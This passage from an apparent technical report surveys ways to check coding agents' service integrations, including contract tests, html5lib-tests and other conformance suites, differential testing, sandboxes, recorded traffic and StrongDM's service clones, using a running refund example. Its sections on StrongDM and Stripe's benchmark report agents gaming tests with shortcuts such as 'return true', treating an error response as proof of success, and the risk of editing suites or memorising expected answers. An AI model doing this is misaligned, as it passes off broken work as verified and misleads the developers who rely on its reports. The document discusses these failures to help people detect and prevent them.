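Schwarz and colleagues also found four real mismatches while writing the HTTP tests. The consumer and the provider were built on different assumptions about a field's value range in two cases, and about whether a field was optional in the other two. Writing a contract can therefore reveal problems that the finished test would probably miss. However, these developers had both sides' code in one repository, while an agent that integrates an outside service sees only one side.

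Contract tests were still uncommon in the available surveys. *No Free Lunch* (2021), a study of industrial microservice systems, found them in 13 of 51 systems, while 47 had unit tests. Waseem, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Design, Monitoring, and Testing of Microservices Systems*, surveyed 106 practitioners and concluded that contract testing was becoming more common. They also found that heavy use of third-party services hindered its adoption. In a separate summary of the 2025 study, Schwarz reports that an industry team later tried to adopt contract testing but failed because other teams would not take part.

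### Contracts that agents write

Pact's documentation now includes two tools for coding agents. One is a skill with instructions for writing and verifying contracts. The other connects the agent to the broker, where it can look up provider states and earlier verification results while it drafts a test. The second tool may be more useful because those records come partly from the provider. The documentation gives no measurements of the drafts' accuracy.

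No published study appears to have replayed a sample of agent-written service contracts against real providers and counted the false expectations. In MockBench, the agents' mock replies often differed from the reference. This is a rough indication of how agents would do on contracts, because the response in a contract is also a prepared reply. An agent with access to a broker might do better.

There is more evidence for a different kind of contract, used in Design by Contract. It consists of preconditions, which must hold before a piece of code runs, and postconditions, which must hold afterwards. For a refund, a precondition might be that the charge's unrefunded amount is at least the amount requested, and a postcondition that the unrefunded amount falls by exactly the amount requested. These conditions apply to every refund, not just one example, but someone can write them without the provider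 confirming them.

*Systematic API Testing Through Model Checking and Executable Contracts* (2026) applies such conditions to web APIs. Its tool, ICEPICK, found all three faults the researchers planted in one system. Contracts the tool inferred from general HTTP conventions did as well as contracts people extended by hand, but three faults are too few to estimate a detection rate.

The largest test with agents comes from Google. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026) collected 90 past bugs from the company's production code, each with the version before and after the fix. They gave the fixed code to two agents with the same model and tools, without the existing tests or any information about the bug. One agent wrote tests directly, while the other first wrote a document listing each function's preconditions and postconditions and based its tests on that.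 A bug counted as detected if the tests passed on the fixed code and at least one failed on the faulty version.

Each agent made five attempts per bug:

| | Tests written directly | Contracts first |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs detected, one attempt | 36.9% | 41.1% |
| Bugs detected, five attempts | 53.4% | 63.2% |
| Branch coverage | 46.4% | 48.9% |
| Tokens used | 244 million | 337 million |

With one attempt, the difference in detection could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.31). With five, it was statistically significant (*p* = 0.035). That result rests on 15 bugs that only one of the agents detected, 12 by the agent that wrote contracts and 3 by the direct agent. Writing contracts also used 38% more tokens, enough for the direct agent to make almost seven attempts instead of five. The extra attempts would probably not have eliminated the difference, because the direct agent's detection rate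 rose by only 1.6 points between the fourth attempt and the fifth.

Tufano and colleagues also had a stronger model judge whether each document included the condition that the bug had violated. The tests detected the bug in 54.9% of attempts when the document included the condition, compared with 19.4% when it didn't. This difference may overstate the benefit of including the condition, since a bug whose condition is easy to state may also be easy to test for. Even with the condition included, the tests missed the bug in almost half of the attempts, often because they used simple inputs or left out a scenario.

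The agent in this study derived its conditions from code that was already correct. An agent working on the refund has no such source for ExamplePay's behaviour. If it wrote contracts from `refunds.py` and the weekly job, one postcondition would be that repeating a request with the same key never pays the customer twice.

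## Conformance suites and reference implementations

An agent does not have to write its own expectations if someone has already published tests for the interface. Open standards often have a set of such tests, called a conformance suite, because many programs implement the same standard and their developers need a shared way to decide which are correct.

A project's own tests usually call its internal functions and record what its developers meant the code to do. A conformance suite's expected results come from the standard. Its cases contain only inputs and outputs, so programs in any language can run them, and its maintainers usually don't develop the program under test. An agent that misreads the standard can make the same mistake in its code and its tests, but the mistake won't affect the suite's expected results. The suite can therefore expose these common-mode errors, as long as it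 covers the behaviour in question.

### One case from html5lib-tests

A browser turns the text of a web page into a tree of nested elements. Many pages contain mistakes, and the HTML5 standard specifies which tree to build even from those. The usual suite for these rules is html5lib-tests, which began in a Python project called html5lib and which browser makers now use. One of its cases, which appears in *HTML5 Parser Test Suite*, a report on a parser written in OCaml, has this input:

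```html
<a>1<p>2</a>3</p>
```

Here `<a>` starts a link and `<p>` starts a paragraph. The link starts before the paragraph but ends inside it. A tree can't represent elements that overlap like this, so the parser has to rearrange them. The test has four steps:

1. A short program, the runner, passes the input to the parser.
2. The runner prints the resulting tree in the format that *Tree Construction Tests* defines, with one line for each element or piece of text and two extra spaces for each level of nesting.
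3. The runner compares the printed tree with the expected one:

```text
| <html>
|   <head>
|   <body>
|     <a>
|       "1"
|     <p>
|       <a>
|         "2"
|       "3"
```

4. The runner counts the errors that the parser reported in the input. There should be two, one for the missing document type and one for the misplaced `</a>`.

The expected tree includes three elements that the input left out (`html`, `head` and `body`) and splits the link in two. The "2" is in a second link inside the paragraph, and the "3" is in the paragraph but outside both links. Someone who didn't know the rule might leave the whole paragraph inside the original link. If an agent made this guess, the suite's case would fail even though the agent's own tests passed.

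The suite is less strict about errors. Only their number has to match, so a parser could report two irrelevant errors and still pass. The runner is another weak point, because the agent usually writes it. A developer should check that it runs every case, including the difficult ones.

### Comparing a program with a trusted one

Sometimes there is no suite, but there is an existing program that developers trust, known as a reference implementation. They can then use differential testing, which gives the same input to the new program and the trusted one and compares the outputs. If *N* is the new program, *R* the reference and *x* an input, the test fails whenever:

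*N*(*x*) ≠ *R*(*x*)

The reference implementation's output serves as the expected result, so nobody has to write one for each input. This makes it practical to test with millions of random inputs, or with whatever real data passes through the program. A conformance suite has far fewer inputs because someone has to work out the right answer for each.

Passing a comparison with a reference implementation shows only that the two programs agree. If the reference handles an input wrongly, the test rejects a correct program and accepts one with the same mistake. An agent that translates the reference line by line, or that was trained on its code, may well copy its mistakes. Some outputs, such as refund identifiers, also legitimately differ between the programs, so the comparison needs looser matching rules for them. Those rules can hide faults, as they can in a contract test.

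### JustHTML and its JavaScript port

Emil Stenström built JustHTML, an HTML parser in Python, with coding agents over a couple of months. In *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents*, on Friendly Bit, he describes the html5lib-tests suite as the agents' measure of progress. The first version passed less than 1% of the tests. The agents gradually raised this to 100%, and reached 100% again after Stenström discarded the code and started over. He also ran the suite on other parsers, and none reached 90%. html5lib, the project where the suite began, passed 88%.

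Stenström then deleted every line that no test ran, assuming that the suite covered everything important. This cut one part of the parser from 786 lines to 453. Since this might have removed too much, he had an agent write a fuzzer, a program that generates unusual inputs to make another program fail. The fuzzer broke the parser, even though the parser passed every test in the suite. After repairs, the parser processed three million generated pages without crashing. This is good evidence against crashes, but it doesn't show that the parser builds the correct tree.

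In a later post, *JustHTML*, Stenström argues that developers don't need to understand code if they have a way to prove that it works. He admits that he doesn't fully understand HTML5's parsing rules himself. The suite makes this a reasonable position for the parser, but JustHTML also has features outside those rules, such as removing dangerous content from pages and converting HTML to Markdown. A perfect parsing score is little evidence that these features are secure. According to OSV's *GHSA vrx2 77f2 ww34*, an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, a release in April 2026 fixed several security flaws in the removal of dangerous content and in other features, most of which affected unusual configurations. GitLab's list of advisories includes another flaw, in the Markdown conversion, that could let an attacker's code run in a reader's browser.

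Willison (2025), in *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*, describes a much quicker project. The agent could read the Python code and run html5lib-tests. With eight prompts and just over four hours of work, it produced about 9,000 lines of JavaScript. Willison gives the number of passing tests as 9,200. The agent's own summary was more detailed:

| Part of the suite | Passed | Skipped |
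|---|---|---|
| Splitting text into tags and other pieces | 6,810 | 0 |
| Building the tree | 1,770 | 12 |
| Writing a tree back out as HTML | 230 | 0 |
| Detecting the character encoding | 82 | 1 |

These figures add up to 8,892 passes, about 300 fewer than Willison's total, so a claim to pass the whole suite should include the number of tests passed. The 13 skipped cases all involve pages that run scripts. After the tests passed, Willison tried the library in a web page and reported no faults, but this was a much lighter check than Stenström's fuzzing.

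### Ladybird's JavaScript engine

Ladybird's developers used both a conformance suite and differential testing when they moved part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. That part translates JavaScript programs into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that the rest of the engine runs. Kling (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, explains that he directed Claude Code and Codex through hundreds of small prompts. The two agents produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks.

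Kling required the new code to produce exactly the same bytecode as the old, so the old code was the main oracle. He checked the match on 52,898 tests from test262, the official JavaScript test suite, and on 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests, and found no regressions in either set. He then browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output for every script on the pages he visited. Ladybird (2026) reported that the Rust version was on by default on all platforms by the end of February.

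"No regressions" means that the new version does no worse than the old one, not that it passes all of test262. If the old version translated some unusual expression wrongly, the requirement for identical output would preserve the mistake. Kling accepted this and put compatibility with the C++ version slightly ahead of correctness. Comparing the two versions was unusually easy because the same script should always produce the same bytecode.

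### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

The largest of these projects, a rewrite of Bun, did not use an outside suite as its main oracle. Bun runs JavaScript outside a browser, and its developers work at Anthropic. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. Up to 64 copies of the model ran at once, and the job took 11 days.

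The agents' Rust version of Bun was tested with Bun's own test suite. Bun's developers had built the suite for the Zig version, so the agents didn't define the behavior it checks for. The tests are written in TypeScript and run on Bun, so they work whichever language Bun is written in. On Linux the suite contains about 60,000 tests and 1.4 million checks. Before merging the new code, Sumner confirmed that every test passed on all six platforms and that the agents had not skipped or deleted any.

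Users and developers nevertheless found 19 regressions, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code called a function inside an `assert`, a check on the program's own state. Zig always runs the function. Rust leaves the equivalent check out of the version that users install, so the function call was left out too. This sometimes broke a feature that updates a web page while a developer edits its code. In another case, an agent left a placeholder value of 64 where the original had 2,048. Bun could then store only about 270,000 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and some projects exceeded the limit.

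Nineteen known regressions are few for a million-line change, and there would probably have been many more without the suite. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. But the file-name limit shows that a fault can get past 60,000 tests when none of them is as large as a real project. Bun's developers have since started using outside tests as well. In version 1.4, they added 1,517 from the suite of Node.js, the older program whose interfaces Bun imitates.

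### A version of make that could build almost nothing

In all these projects, the tests existed before the agents started. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) had agents derive most of the tests themselves. The agents, running in Claude Code with Opus 4.8, wrote new versions of ten Linux utilities in C. They worked from the manuals and were not allowed to read or run the originals.

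An agent turned each manual into a checklist of features, then turned the checklist into tests. The researchers also added public tests where they existed. Other agents designed the program, wrote it, compared it with the manual and looked for security flaws. Each reviewer started in a fresh session and had not written the code.

`make` builds a program from its source files by following a list of rules. The agents' version passed all the agent-written tests and went through more than 20 reviews, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers then used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, including PostgreSQL and SQLite. These builds exposed many missing features, which took about another week to add.

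The tests had a sound source, a manual written by people, but many were too weak or too simple to serve as evidence. The clearest examples come from `less`, which displays long texts one screen at a time. The agents' version accepted and stored 11 command-line options but never used them. These faults remained after four reviews and a suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, partly because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option. An integration test that checks only for status code 201 has the same weakness.

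Shafique and colleagues recommend the original projects' test suites as an independent check, along with manual testing and realistic use. For `make`, though, they say real builds revealed the gaps. Upstream tests can also miss faults. The agents' version of `grep` lacked an option described in the manual, and four reviews, the agents' tests and the tests from `grep`'s own repository all failed to catch it.

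The sources were also inconsistent. One manual contradicted itself, some upstream tests required behaviour that no manual mentioned, and some original programs did not do what their manuals described. When the documentation and tests left a question open, a researcher could run the original program on the same input and decide which behaviour to follow. This was differential testing on a small scale, with a person judging the differences.

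The results were more favourable in the study's main measurement, fuzz testing, where the finished programs were usually at least as reliable as the human-written ones, with fewer memory errors but more infinite loops. This is consistent with the `make` example, because fuzz testing looks for crashes and hangs, and ignoring an option causes neither.

### Which side of an integration a suite tests

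A parser or a build tool implements a standard, whereas an integration usually involves two programs on opposite sides of one. A suite may test the provider, the consumer or both:

| Suite | Purpose of the standard | What the suite tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenID certification | Signing in to one website with an account from another | Providers and consumers |
| Model Context Protocol conformance tests | Connecting AI applications to tools and data | Providers and consumers |
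| Kubernetes conformance | Running programs across many computers | Providers |
| FHIR validator | Exchanging health records | Records from either side |

OpenID's tests for consumers can catch errors that an agent's own mock would miss. The suite acts as the provider and sends some deliberately invalid responses, such as proof of identity with an invalid signature, which the consumer must reject. An agent that forgot to check signatures would be unlikely to write a mock that returned an invalid signature, so its own tests would pass even though the website it built accepted forged logins.

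The Model Context Protocol's test suite also takes the opposite role from the software it tests. To test a server, which provides the tools, the suite connects to it as an AI application would. To test an application, the suite starts its own server and checks the messages the application sends.

Companies that sell or distribute Kubernetes run a shared set of tests on their own versions and submit the results for certification. The tests don't examine the programs that use Kubernetes, so an agent can't run them to check its own integration. But a program that relies only on the tested behaviour should work the same way on any certified version, so it is reasonable to try the integration on a small local copy first.

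The FHIR validator checks health records exchanged between programs against the FHIR standard and, if the user chooses, against the extra rules of a particular country or project. It resembles the schema validators that check ExamplePay's requests, but it also applies rules that connect several fields and checks medical codes against official lists. A record that passes these checks can still describe the wrong patient. In the United States, a separate tool called Inferno tests the servers that provide health records.

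Client developers often have fewer testing resources than server developers. When a group of companies published Open Responses, a shared interface for AI models, in January 2026, Willison welcomed its tests for servers but noted that clients had no equivalent. A developer could run a client against a server that had passed, which would cover the normal cases. But a good client test would also include malformed responses, which a correct server wouldn't send.

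### Gaps and errors in the suites

Certification covers only the features that the suite tests, and suites often leave out optional ones. Kubernetes conformance, for example, covers only stable features that every vendor's version must have. If an agent's code depends on an optional feature or on one company's addition to the standard, certification doesn't show that the feature exists in another vendor's version or works the same way there. Like a contract test, certification applies to a particular release and doesn't cover later changes.

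A failing case does not always mean there is a bug in the program, because suites can also be wrong or out of date. While Stenström was working on JustHTML, the maintainers of html5lib-tests added cases for a new HTML element, so a parser that had passed every case could then fail some. Such additions may also explain part of html5lib's score of 88%, because its developers have maintained it only irregularly.

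An agent that suspects an error in a suite should not be allowed to correct it alone, since changing the expected result is also the easiest way to hide a fault in the code being tested. Mozilla's rules for its copy of html5lib-tests are a useful model. If Firefox's engine fails a case, developers add the input to a separate list of exceptions and leave the test in place. They also send any test changes back to the shared project, where people outside Mozilla can review them.

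Even a correct suite can mislead if the agent fits its code to the known cases. At the extreme, a program could store the 9,200 inputs of html5lib-tests with their expected outputs and look up each answer. It would pass every test and fail on almost any other page. Stenström found a mild version of this in JustHTML's early code, where some nested conditions matched the test data exactly, but he saw no sign of it in later versions. *Building to the Test* (2026) warns more generally that if an agent could run the checker while it worked, a passing score doesn't show that it built what the user requested.

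Fresh inputs are the best way to find out whether the agent's code only stores the suite's expected answers. A lookup table would immediately fail a differential test on random pages, because it would have no stored answers for them. Withholding part of the suite from the agent until the end has a similar effect.

For most commercial services, no conformance suite or reference implementation is available. ExamplePay designed its own interface, so there is no shared standard for refunds, no suite to run and no second implementation to compare it with. Even a shared standard might not be enough to test for duplicate refunds. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has drafted one for the header that carries idempotency keys, but the draft lets each service decide how long its keys last. A suite based on that draft could test whether ExamplePay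 recognises a prompt repeat of a request. It would have no expected result for a repeat 25 hours later, when the shop's weekly job could pay a customer twice.

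## Running against live services, recordings and clones

Repeating a refund request after 25 hours is the surest way to learn how ExamplePay handles the repeat. A developer can send the requests to the live service, where real money moves, or to the sandbox. A developer who can't do either on every test run can replay a recording of earlier traffic, or run the code against a behavioural clone that imitates ExamplePay on the developer's own machine.

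| | What it captures | What it costs | How it goes stale | Refund faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live call | The deployed service's responses and their effects | Fees, side effects and rate limits | Each result is current only on the day of the run | All four, though (d) needs a repeat after 24 hours |
| Sandbox | The same, from the provider's test copy | A test account, usually with rate limits | Its version or settings may differ from production's | All four, where its rules match production's |
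| Recording | Particular requests and their responses | One live or sandbox session, then almost nothing | The provider changes and the file does not | (a) and (b); (c) with strict matching; (d) only if someone recorded a late repeat |
| Clone | The rules its builder knew about | Work to build and update it, after which runs are cheap | The provider changes and the clone does not | (a) and (b); (c) and (d) only if the clone has the relevant rule |

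Faults (a) and (b), the missing package and the missing method, appear in every row because the test runs the real weekly job using ExamplePay's real library. Either fault stops the program before anything reaches the network. The rows differ in whether the test detects the invented field and the mistaken belief that repeats are always safe, because only the provider's side of the exchange can reveal those faults.

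### A refund test that checks the balance

In the sandbox, a test of `refund_part` might look like this, with `sandbox` standing for ExamplePay's real client and a test key:

```python
charge = sandbox.charges.create(amount=8000, card="test_card")
refund_part(sandbox, charge["id"], 2500, key="order-17")

after = sandbox.charges.retrieve(charge["id"])
assert after["amount_refunded"] == 2500
```

The first run stops at `create_partial`. The agent changes that to `create`, and the second run ends with an error from ExamplePay about `notify_customer`. The agent removes that field, and the third run passes. An agent could do all this in a few minutes.

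The last two lines read ExamplePay's own record of the charge instead of relying on the identifier that `refund_part` returned. The same check can expose fault (d) if the test repeats the request with the same key 25 hours later. The refunded amount should still be 2,500, but it will be 5,000. However, as with the provider state in a contract test, the agent has no reason to think of the delay, and an immediate repeat would seem to confirm its belief.

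A sandbox whose settings differ from production's can expose a fault or hide it. Checkout.com's sandbox keys are short-lived, so a test there would expose the same fault within three minutes. In a sandbox that never deleted keys, the test would support the false belief however long it waited.

### Stripe's integration benchmark

Stripe has measured how well coding agents use this kind of access. *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?*, by Liang and Ho, describes a benchmark of 11 environments. Each is a realistic starting project with code, databases, scripts and test keys for Stripe's API, and has one or more integration tasks. Every model ran in the same agent software and had a terminal, a browser and Stripe-specific search tools.

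Most graders are automated tests that exercise the finished software through API calls, its web pages or both. Some also inspect the objects the run created in Stripe. In one full-stack task, the agent completes a payment in the browser. The grader then checks for a matching successful Checkout Session, Stripe's record of a customer's visit to its payment page, which an agent can't produce with a mock.

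The tasks fall into three groups. Backend tasks include data migrations and API version changes. Full-stack tasks add a web page and require the agent to use a browser. The "gym" sets are exercises on a single product, such as subscriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on four full-stack tasks, and GPT-5.2 averaged 73% on two gym sets. The best runs averaged 63 turns.

In one gym set, the agents received 20 ready-made payment pages and had to reconstruct the API calls that had produced them. This meant identifying the products and quantities on each page, finding the products in Stripe's catalogue, and working out settings such as shipping charges and tax collection. The agents supplied more than 80% of the correct parameters. On one page, the best agent opened a drop-down menu to find hidden colour options.

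These scores cover only a handful of tasks, and both models date from late 2025. *Stripe evals* (Prasad, Mak and Kurse, 2026) reports November 2026 results from a new, larger benchmark, which tested 14 combinations of model and agent software on 69 scenarios, with and without a Stripe plugin that guides agents. The average score was 78.1%, but an average of 29.4% of runs met every necessary criterion. GPT-6 Astra with the plugin scored highest on both measures, at 90.0% and 52.9%. Known weaknesses include agents' preference for older Stripe interfaces.

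The tasks are different, so these figures don't show whether agents have improved since the first benchmark. The gap between the two averages can be large because an agent that meets most criteria may still rarely meet all of them. If a scenario had five independent criteria and an agent met each one 78% of the time, it would meet all five 29% of the time (0.78^5). For payments, the stricter figure matters more, since Liang and Ho count a mostly correct integration as a failure.

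### An error mistaken for success

Some backend tasks in the first benchmark required agents to upgrade Stripe's library across a breaking change while keeping the program's behaviour the same. To check their work, some agents sent requests with data that did not exist in Stripe, received status code 400 (invalid request), and considered the task complete. One agent took the error as a sign that the endpoint worked, because "it's returning a proper Stripe error for an invalid customer ID".

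The error was some evidence. It suggested that the program had started and that its request had reached Stripe. But the upgrade was supposed to preserve what the program did for real customers, and the code that handles a successful response never ran. An observation *E* supports the claim that the code is correct only if:

P(*E* | correct) > P(*E* | faulty)

With an invented customer, a good upgrade and a bad one will often both produce a 400, so the two probabilities are nearly equal.

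An agent could make the same mistake with refunds. If it called `refund_part` with a made-up charge, ExamplePay would return an error with or without `notify_customer`, and an agent that expected an error wouldn't notice a problem. The sandbox test avoids this by creating a charge first and then requiring a particular balance. In a more successful run of Stripe's benchmark, the agent likewise wrote scripts to generate test data and used that data to check its final version. A developer can confirm that the test can fail by running it on a version of `refund_part` that refunds nothing, as in mutation testing.

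A run can also fail for reasons unrelated to the integration. In another of Stripe's tasks, an agent filling in a payment form accidentally selected the frame around it, so its typing no longer reached the fields. Refreshing the page would have fixed this, but the agent decided it could not recover and gave up.

Even a good test covers only the situations someone thought to create. Practitioners cited in InfoQ's *Stripe Benchmark Shows AI Agents Build Integrations but Struggle with Validation* say that many agent evaluations leave out idempotency, retries and errors in a key's permissions, all of which often cause real failures. Fault (d) involves both idempotency and retries.

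### What makes live testing difficult

Calls to a live service often cost little. Mazhar, Alam and colleagues, in *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, ran 189 tests from Orleans, a Microsoft project, against Azure's storage services. The tests make more than 120,000 calls, and 500 complete runs cost $74.50, or about 15 cents per run. Tests that have to rent machines cost more, and the developer has to wait for the machines to start.

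Rate limits can be more of a problem, especially for agents that test constantly. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) describes a benchmark for code that sets up cloud infrastructure. Its first version used Amazon's real cloud, AWS, where network delays and rate limits often hindered it. The new version uses LocalStack, which emulates AWS on the developer's own machine.

Live services also make rare situations hard to test. *MockMaster* (Asif, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a beach-equipment rental program that relies on a weather service. The program has a fault that appears only when the forecast combines sunshine and light winds with dangerous surf, which a live test might not encounter for months. MockMaster uses a language model to generate varied responses from the API's specification, and adds timeouts and server errors. In ten web services it exposed 119 distinct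 server errors. This is useful evidence about the consumer's code, but it can't show what the provider really does, because the responses come from a specification and a model.

Asif and colleagues also name side effects as a reason developers avoid repeated tests on real services. A refund test on the live ExamplePay sends money to a real card, and a test message on Slack reaches whoever is in the channel. Developers can limit the harm by using their own cards and private channels, but an agent that repairs and reruns a failing test 20 times will repeat the side effect each time.

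An agent's credentials determine how much damage its mistakes can do. Banna's *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* describes a tool that gives each environment its own credentials and starts agents in the development environment. Developers can also cap what an agent spends with each provider. Banna says this protects production even if an agent departs from its instructions. The protection works only if the agent can't find the production key anywhere, including in old configuration files.

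### Recording and replaying traffic

A recording lets a developer contact the real service once and reuse the result. *Enhanced Playback of Automated Service Emulation Models Using Entropy Analysis* (2016) describes the basic idea as an established way to imitate the services around a large business system. For the refund test it works like this:

1. The developer places a recorder between ExamplePay's library and the network, and runs the test against the sandbox.
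2. The recorder passes each request on and keeps a copy of the request and its response.
3. It replaces secrets with placeholders and writes the pairs to a file.
4. On later runs, it intercepts each request and reduces it to a signature, such as the method, the path and selected parts of the body.
5. If a saved request has the same signature, it returns the saved response without using the network.
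6. If no saved request matches, the tool returns an error, finds an approximate match or calls the real service, depending on its settings.

Step 3 matters because the shop's API key travels with every request, and the responses may contain customers' names and addresses. Developers usually store recordings with the code, where a secret stays in the project's history even after someone deletes it from the file. The recorder should therefore remove secrets before it writes anything. If ExamplePay returns a temporary token that the next request must carry, the recorder should use the same placeholder in both places, or the second request will no longer match its recording. A sandbox with made-up customers avoids most of this work. If a real key ends up in a shared recording, the developer should revoke it.

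The signature in step 4 determines which faults a replay can hide. If it includes every part of the request, a timestamp or session token that changes on every run will prevent a match. *Weblica* (2026), which records websites to train web-browsing agents, uses rules to remove such values from addresses, headers and bodies. Its software finds these values by recording a session, playing it back, and comparing the requests that failed to match with the originals.

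Ignoring too much of a request when matching it to a recording is also risky. Many programs generate a random `Idempotency-Key` header for each request, so a developer might tell the recorder to ignore it. A repeat of one refund and a separate refund of the same amount would then have the same signature, and a test could no longer distinguish them. If the recorder ignores the body, a request with an invented field, such as `notify_customer`, will match a recording of a correct request and get its successful response. With strict matching, the request would match no recording and the test would fail.

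*MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) shows that a replay tool can return the wrong response to a request that nobody recorded. The payment service in Sock Shop, a demonstration web shop, declines charges above $100. The recorded traffic contains no declined payment, so when a test charges $100.01, the tool returns the closest recording, which is an approval.

*NovaFabric* (2026) records and replays the runs of AI agents, and by default it stops the replay with an error at any divergence from the recording. This is safer than calling the real service when a request has no matching recording. The developer has to make a new recording, which is inconvenient but does not give a false result. Calling the real service is convenient while someone is writing a test, but on a server that runs tests automatically with a live key, a routine test could issue a real refund.

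In Zhang's experiments, record-and-replay returned the right values in at most 1% of 110 scenarios from three systems. This understates how well recordings work in ordinary use, because Zhang chose scenarios that the recorded traffic did not cover, and the recordings from two of the systems contained no response bodies. However, a more elaborate method that adapts recorded responses to new requests reached only 7%, even when it had real response bodies.

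Recordings work best for the situations they contain, and only until the provider changes the service. Tests that replay old recordings still pass after such a change, so developers need to record again on a schedule and compare the new responses with the old ones.

### StrongDM's clones

Because a clone has its own rules and stored data, it can respond to requests that nobody recorded. StrongDM, a security company, made clones central to its testing. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the company's AI team forbids people to write or review code. The agents soon learned to pass narrow tests with shortcuts such as `return true`, so the team now keeps its test scenarios outside the code and runs them against the clones.

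The StrongDM team's software manages users' permissions across several connected services. *Digital Twin Universe* lists clones of Okta, which handles sign-ins, and of Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. The clones let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour without reaching rate limits, paying for API calls or triggering abuse detection. The team can also test failures that would be dangerous or impossible to cause in the live services.

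In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) writes that, as he understood it, the team made the clones by giving a service's public API documentation to coding agents, which built an imitation of the service as a single program and then a simple user interface for it. Jay Taylor, who created the clones, added that each one had to work with the service's most popular client libraries, unmodified.

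A client library is a good check on names and formats because it contains the paths it calls and the fields it reads, and the StrongDM agents did not write it. But it covers only the client's side of the exchange. ExamplePay's library, for example, would send an idempotency key correctly and would contain no information about when ExamplePay deletes the key.

McCarthy argues that developers could always have built such clones, but that building them cost too much before coding agents. Willison saw working clones of about half a dozen services in October 2025, when the three-person team was three months old. The method may still be expensive, since the team recommends spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on model use.

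A clone has an advantage over the live service for fault (d), because its developer can give it an adjustable clock. A test could make a refund, move the clock forward 25 hours, repeat the request and check the balance in less than a second. This would catch the fault only if the clone deletes its keys after 24 hours, which it would not do if the agent had built it on the same assumption as `refunds.py`.

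### How closely a clone can match the service

StrongDM guards against this by comparing each clone with the live service "until we stop finding behavioral differences". Such comparisons are a form of differential testing, with the real service as the reference. If *C* is the clone, *P* the provider and *T* the set of request sequences that the team compared, the result is:

*C*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) for every *x* in *T*

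Results for the tested sequences don't extend to others without a further assumption. If the team drew *n* sequences at random from those its software will send in production, and the clone matched the live service on all of them, the team can be 95% confident that the two differ on fewer than about 3/*n* of such sequences. For 3,000 comparisons, that is one in a thousand. But an hour of testing cannot include a sequence in which one request repeats another from the day before. The live service's rate limits also restrict the number of comparisons. StrongDM's account doesn't state how many comparisons were made or how many differences they revealed.

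Loose matching rules can hide faults here too. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) compares two versions of a banking system with identifiers and timestamps masked, and notes that the comparison would miss a defect that affected only those values.

Documentation alone is a weaker basis for checking an integration than comparison with the real service. In *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (2025), Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues propose using a language model to generate emulators of cloud services from their documentation. They warn that the documentation may contain errors or be out of date, and that the emulator would reproduce any errors or outdated behavior. Their design therefore includes a second stage that runs the same calls on the emulator and the real cloud.

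Bhatnagar and colleagues would derive the tests from the emulator's rules instead of making random calls. If the documentation states that a user can't delete a public address while it is attached to a machine, one test would try to delete an attached address and another a free one. This covers the known rules efficiently. They also plan to look for missing rules by running programs on both the emulator and the real service, but this finds a missing rule only if a program triggers it. People who write emulators by hand miss rules too. LocalStack let users delete a virtual network that still contained an internet gateway, which AWS doesn't allow.

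The best measurements of such differences come from Mazhar, Alam and colleagues, who compared two widely used emulators with the real services. The emulators were LocalStack and Azurite, Microsoft's emulator of Azure's storage services. They sent the same generated calls to the emulators and the real services through the providers' client libraries, then compared the responses and some of the stored data. Of 255 API operations, 94 (37%) behaved differently in at least one case. The emulators' developers had certified 37 of those 94 as fully supported.

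Comparing responses alone would have missed seven of the differences. For example, when a program asked to restore a deleted storage container, Azurite and Azure returned the same response, but Azure restored the container with its contents while Azurite created an empty one. Other differences came from rules that appeared only in text written for people. The emulators often accepted requests that lacked the required authorisation, which accounted for 8% of the differences.

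Timing caused some of the most serious differences. Azure deletes a container in the background, so a program that immediately tries to create another with the same name may get an error. Azurite finishes the deletion before it responds. A DurableTask test that deletes and recreates a container this way always passed on Azurite but failed on Azure.

Whether a clone gives reliable test results depends on the integration. Mazhar, Alam and colleagues also ran the test suites of ten projects on both the emulators and the cloud, and five of the projects had tests whose results changed. Of the 100 changed results, 96 were passes on the emulator that became failures on the real service, although 79 of these came from one project, DurableTask. The other five projects had the same results in both places, partly because their tests used few of the affected operations.

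Emulators can also omit the real service's limits, which makes them attractive for testing but can hide failures. The banking study used moto, another AWS emulator, which does not reproduce Amazon's delays or its throttling of frequent requests. If the shop's weekly job sent 500 refunds at once, a clone like this would accept them all, while ExamplePay might reject most of them for exceeding its rate limit.

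A more capable model doesn't make up for missing information about the service it imitates. Zhang had Claude Sonnet imitate a service, generating each response as the request arrived. It produced the right values in 93% of scenarios when it had the service's source code, the consumer's code and summaries of recorded traffic, but in only 18% without the service's source code. Zhang gave 90 of the failed scenarios to two stronger models, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, and 79 still failed with both. One example of a real response helped much more, raising the share of responses with the right structure from 33% to 77%. The models did not have the services' documentation, which would probably also have helped.

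The shop is in the weaker position because it does not have ExamplePay's source code, but it can still divide its tests between a clone and the real service. Mazhar, Alam and colleagues built a tool that runs a test on the cloud only if the test uses an operation known to behave differently on the emulator, and runs the rest on the emulator. This cost considerably less than running every test on the cloud. The shop could run thousands of ordinary refunds on its clone every day and keep the sandbox for a smaller set. To test repeating a refund after 25 hours, it could make a small purchase on the live service with the company's own card, so that any second refund would go to the company.

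## Who writes and keeps the reference

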